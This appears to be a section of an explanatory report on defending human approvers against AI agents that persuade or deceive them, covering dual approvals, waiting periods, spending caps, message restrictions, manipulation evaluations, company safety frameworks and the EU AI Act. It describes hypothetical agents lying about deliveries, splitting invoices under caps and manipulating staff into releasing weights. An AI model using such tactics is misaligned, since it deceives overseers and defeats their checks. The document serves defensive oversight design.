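Requiring two approvals also blocks more legitimate work. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of good requests, requiring both to approve raises the rate to almost 10%. A low error rate per request is not enough if the requester can keep trying. If the process wrongly approves 4% of bad requests, 20 attempts have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. One refusal should therefore block similar requests until somebody has investigated.

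### Waiting periods, reversible actions and caps

A waiting period holds an approved action for a fixed time before it takes effect. As with delayed bank payments, it helps most when somebody uses the time to check. The manufacturer could hold any first payment to a new supplier for 48 hours and automatically notify the warehouse and the head of purchasing, who haven't heard the story and could each cancel the payment.

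Some payments really are urgent, so the company needs a way to shorten the wait. But fraudsters usually claim urgency too. If the approver can waive the delay alone, a fraudster with a convincing story about a production stoppage can get past both the approval and the delay. Someone other than the approver should decide on exceptions.

Software can also replace some irreversible actions with reversible ones. An agent can archive files instead of deleting them, or save an email as a draft instead of sending it. For a purchase, the manufacturer could pay into escrow, where a third party holds the money until the warehouse confirms delivery. The confirmation should not come from the agent, because an agent that lied about the parts once could lie again.

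Reversal works only if someone discovers the mistake in time. An archive that keeps files for 30 days is no help on day 40.

A cap on what one person can approve limits the loss even when nobody notices the fraud. If the cap is €5,000 per approval, Northfield could split its €18,400 invoice into four invoices of €4,600. The cap should therefore apply to the total each supplier receives in a month. A fraudster could then invent four suppliers, so the company also needs a monthly limit for all new suppliers combined. If that limit is €5,000 and staff compare payments with deliveries every month, the fraud should cost about €5,000 before they find it.

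Limits on other actions need different units. A company can cap the number of customer records an agent may export, or install new software on ten machines before the rest. These limits are less exact than a limit on money, because one record or machine may be far more important than another.

### Restricting how an agent argues its case

Companies can also restrict what an agent tells the approver. Limits on message length have the most direct support from tests on people. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it was made slower and terser, though the experiment measured opinions rather than approvals. A strict limit would also hinder an honest agent that needs space to explain an unusual payment. One compromise is to limit the agent's own argument but let the approver open as many original documents as needed.

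A fixed format goes further by leaving the agent no room to argue. The request might contain only the payee, amount, order number and delivery record. Removing the agent's explanation protected one of Kodathala and colleagues' simulated approvers. The study of the Cumulative Consent Ledger involved people, but no agent tried to persuade them. A fixed format also needs a trustworthy source for each field, because an agent that can write "delivered" in the delivery field can still deceive the approver.

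A less restrictive option is to have a weaker AI model rewrite the agent's messages before the approver reads them. This could remove flattery and pressure, but a false claim about a delivery would probably remain. The weaker model could also rewrite what the approver types, so that the agent learns less about their habits and worries. Nobody appears to have tested this with human approvers.

Rotating reviewers makes it harder for an agent to build a relationship with one person or learn which arguments that person accepts, but its effect on persuasion by agents is also untested. A newcomer may know less about the company's suppliers and so rely more on what the agent says, which could cancel out the benefit. Preventing the agent from remembering individual approvers would provide some of the same protection without replacing an experienced manager.

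Records of conversations let a colleague or auditor see which arguments led to an approval and look for patterns across conversations. They help only if somebody reads them, which usually happens after the decision. Employees may also be reluctant to ask an agent basic questions if their employer keeps a full record.

Advice from a separate AI has shown promise in helping people reach correct answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they could not read, while two copies of a language model argued for different answers. Participants who read the debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those who did not. But the debaters could see the whole story, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. Two AI systems arguing about Northfield might have only the same forged emails to work from. Misleading messages can also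 influence automated approvers, as Boots (2026) found with one small language model in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*.

Some proposals for AI developers apply separation of duties to conversations with a newly trained model. Only a few specially chosen employees would talk to the model, and they could not change its permissions or access its weights, so a model that persuaded one of them would gain little directly. They would work in pairs and take regular breaks, and someone else would be able to restore the previous model within a minute.

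The arrangement could fail if the persuaded employee persuades a colleague who does have access, and a sincere human colleague may be more convincing than the AI. It would also be expensive for companies whose engineers use new models as coding assistants. Developers could test the arrangement cheaply by training a strong model to steer a weaker one that stands in for the employee, but the strong model might find tricks that work only on other models.

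### Training and warning approvers

Research on phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malware, gives the best indication of what training can achieve at work. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of a California health system through ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Employees who received training after falling for a message failed only 1.7% less often than untrained employees. Many closed the training page almost immediately.

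Better training can have a larger effect, but the effect fades. Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) tested employees of a German public authority after a phishing course. The employees were still better at recognising phishing messages after four months, but not after six. Reminders helped restore the improvement, so a company should budget for repeated training rather than a single course.

In a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at a large company, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) found that warnings on suspicious emails reduced dangerous clicks, though longer, more detailed warnings worked no better than short ones. The warnings appeared only on emails that the company's software had flagged as suspicious, and Northfield's invoice may not look suspicious.

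A general notice that an AI wrote something seems much less useful than an instruction to phone the warehouse before any first payment, which gives the approver a specific check to make. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written policy messages with different labels naming the author. Most people believed the labels, but knowing that an AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive. An approver who already knows that a request comes from an agent would probably gain little from a reminder.

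Lain and colleagues also found that employees who reported suspicious emails could help the company detect new attacks quickly, and that they kept reporting throughout the study. Some people will inevitably be fooled, but one sceptical employee can protect the others. The manufacturer could apply this by giving everyone who sees a pending payment a button that puts the payment on hold.

### Training models not to manipulate, and testing whether they do

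Developers can make models less likely to deceive people by rewarding honesty and penalising deception during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, and applying such methods at more stages of training. Mythos 5's conduct in AISI's test shows why developers should not rely on this training alone. It can also make a model better at appearing honest, so developers need evidence from the model's behaviour.

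Manipulation evaluations are meant to provide it. Google DeepMind (2026) measures efficacy, how well a model changes people's beliefs or behaviour, as well as propensity, how readily it uses manipulative methods. Its procedure has three phases:

1. Researchers recruit participants and record their attitudes.
2. They randomly assign each participant to a comparison without AI, to a model with no explicit instruction to steer them, or to a model with such an instruction.
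3. They measure attitudes again, give participants a chance to act, survey them and explain the experiment.

The two measures call for different responses. A model that is good at manipulation but rarely attempts it might be safe with an honest user and dangerous with a criminal. A model that often attempts manipulation but rarely succeeds has a training problem that could become serious as its abilities improve. Neither measure shows how the model would treat an approver it had worked with for months.

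### Persuasion in the companies' safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that list the abilities they test for and the safeguards each would trigger. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four risks: persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons such as biological agents, and model autonomy. OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). A high enough persuasion score could therefore have held back a release.

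OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risk categories in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that tracked risks should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI decided to handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks. Fortune reports that other specialists welcomed the framework's clearer categories and its greater attention to models that evade safeguards.

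The criteria are a reasonable basis for treating political propaganda differently from a biological weapon, since propaganda usually works slowly and other people can answer it. They are less convincing when the person being persuaded is an approver, because an engineer persuaded to release a model's weights could cause irreversible harm within minutes. AISI's experiments also show that researchers can measure at least some kinds of persuasion.

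OpenAI has since listed harmful manipulation again, as one of four systemic risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The definition focuses on influence operations, election interference and other campaigns aimed at public opinion. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets risk tiers only for the other three risks. It prefers to monitor models after release rather than test their ability to manipulate beforehand. Monitoring could reveal a propaganda campaign, but it would come too late if a model had already manipulated the staff deciding whether to release it.

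Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, a threshold beyond which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company had also developed new tests with human participants. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold but labels it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", reasonably resulting in severe harm.

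A model at that level would need a safety case before external release. Google recommends moderate protection for the model's weights, partly because manipulation would cause harm more slowly than some other threats and society could defend itself.

The threshold covers people who misuse a model, and Google requires the related safeguards only for external release. It therefore does not cover a model that manipulates Google's own staff. A separate threshold, for models with enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control, partly covers this case. Google promises regular risk assessments for such models, including when staff use them internally, but the definition of this second threshold does not mention persuasion. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes several of the April 2026 changes but criticises the framework for relying on internal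 judgement with limited outside accountability.

The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not persuasion. For misaligned AI, Anthropic recommends that developers gather evidence that their models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. It also warns that AI that does much of the research behind a safety assessment may have manipulated the evidence. This warning is more relevant to the problem of a persuaded approver than a threshold for election interference would be. Under its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, Anthropic does assess harmful manipulation.

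Both OpenAI and Anthropic give manipulation its own category in the documents they wrote for regulators, but not in their main voluntary frameworks. Legal pressure probably explains much of this difference, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. The category alone guarantees little, since OpenAI's document does not set a level of manipulative ability that would stop a release.

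### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. A system falls under the main ban if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- It materially distorts people's behaviour, or somebody intends it to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
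- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

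An agent that lies about a delivery to get a payment approved could meet these conditions. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 suggest that the ban can apply even if nobody designed the system to manipulate, for example if it learned manipulative techniques in training. But a regulator would have to show that the lie changed the manager's decision, that losing €18,400 is a significant harm, and perhaps that a company's loss counts as harm to a person.

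The ban does not cover most persuasion. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and lets people decide freely. An agent that gives the manager 37 accurate reasons to pay Northfield would probably be persuading lawfully, even if the number of reasons overwhelmed the manager. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so it may not protect a developer's staff from an unreleased model.

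Article 5 gives established companies a strong reason not to sell manipulative agents, but a fine imposed years later will not reverse the payment.

### What the extra checks cost

Westbrook and colleagues found that each double-check of a medicine took an average of 6.4 minutes of staff time, or 107 hours per thousand doses. If a second review of an agent's action took as long, checking 200 actions a day would occupy nearly three full-time employees. Reviewing only the ten most consequential actions would take about an hour.

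Technical monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much as running the monitored models. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also paused one type of training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Restrictions on an agent's messages have a less visible drawback, since an approver may refuse a good request that the agent could not explain. Delays can make a company miss a discount or stop a production line that really does need parts.

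These drawbacks are an argument for taking people out of routine decisions. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) describes human approval as a common security measure but not always a recommended one, and predicts that companies will deploy agents by the thousands. Nobody can carefully read every request from that many agents. Software can apply a payment limit the same way every time, however persuasive the request. People would then write the rules and judge rare cases, with more time for each.

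The argument works best for actions that are frequent, reversible and easy to describe in a rule, such as paying a known supplier for goods the warehouse has received. It is weaker where the rule would need information that software doesn't have. People can also write bad rules, as Yan's participants did when their own rules protected them less well than deciding on each action individually.

Moving judgement into rules also makes the rules a more valuable target. Approving one Northfield invoice loses €18,400, but a manager persuaded to exempt urgent suppliers from the delivery check may approve many such invoices without seeing them. Rule changes therefore need stronger protections than single payments do, such as approval by a second person, a waiting period and an expiry date.

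People who judge only rare cases may also lose practice. Airport screeners almost never see a real weapon, so software inserts false images of weapons into the X-ray display and records whether the screeners notice them. A company could similarly send reviewers a random sample of routine requests along with a few harmless fakes. This would keep reviewers in practice and let the company measure how many bad requests they catch, which it needs to know before deciding how much one person can approve.
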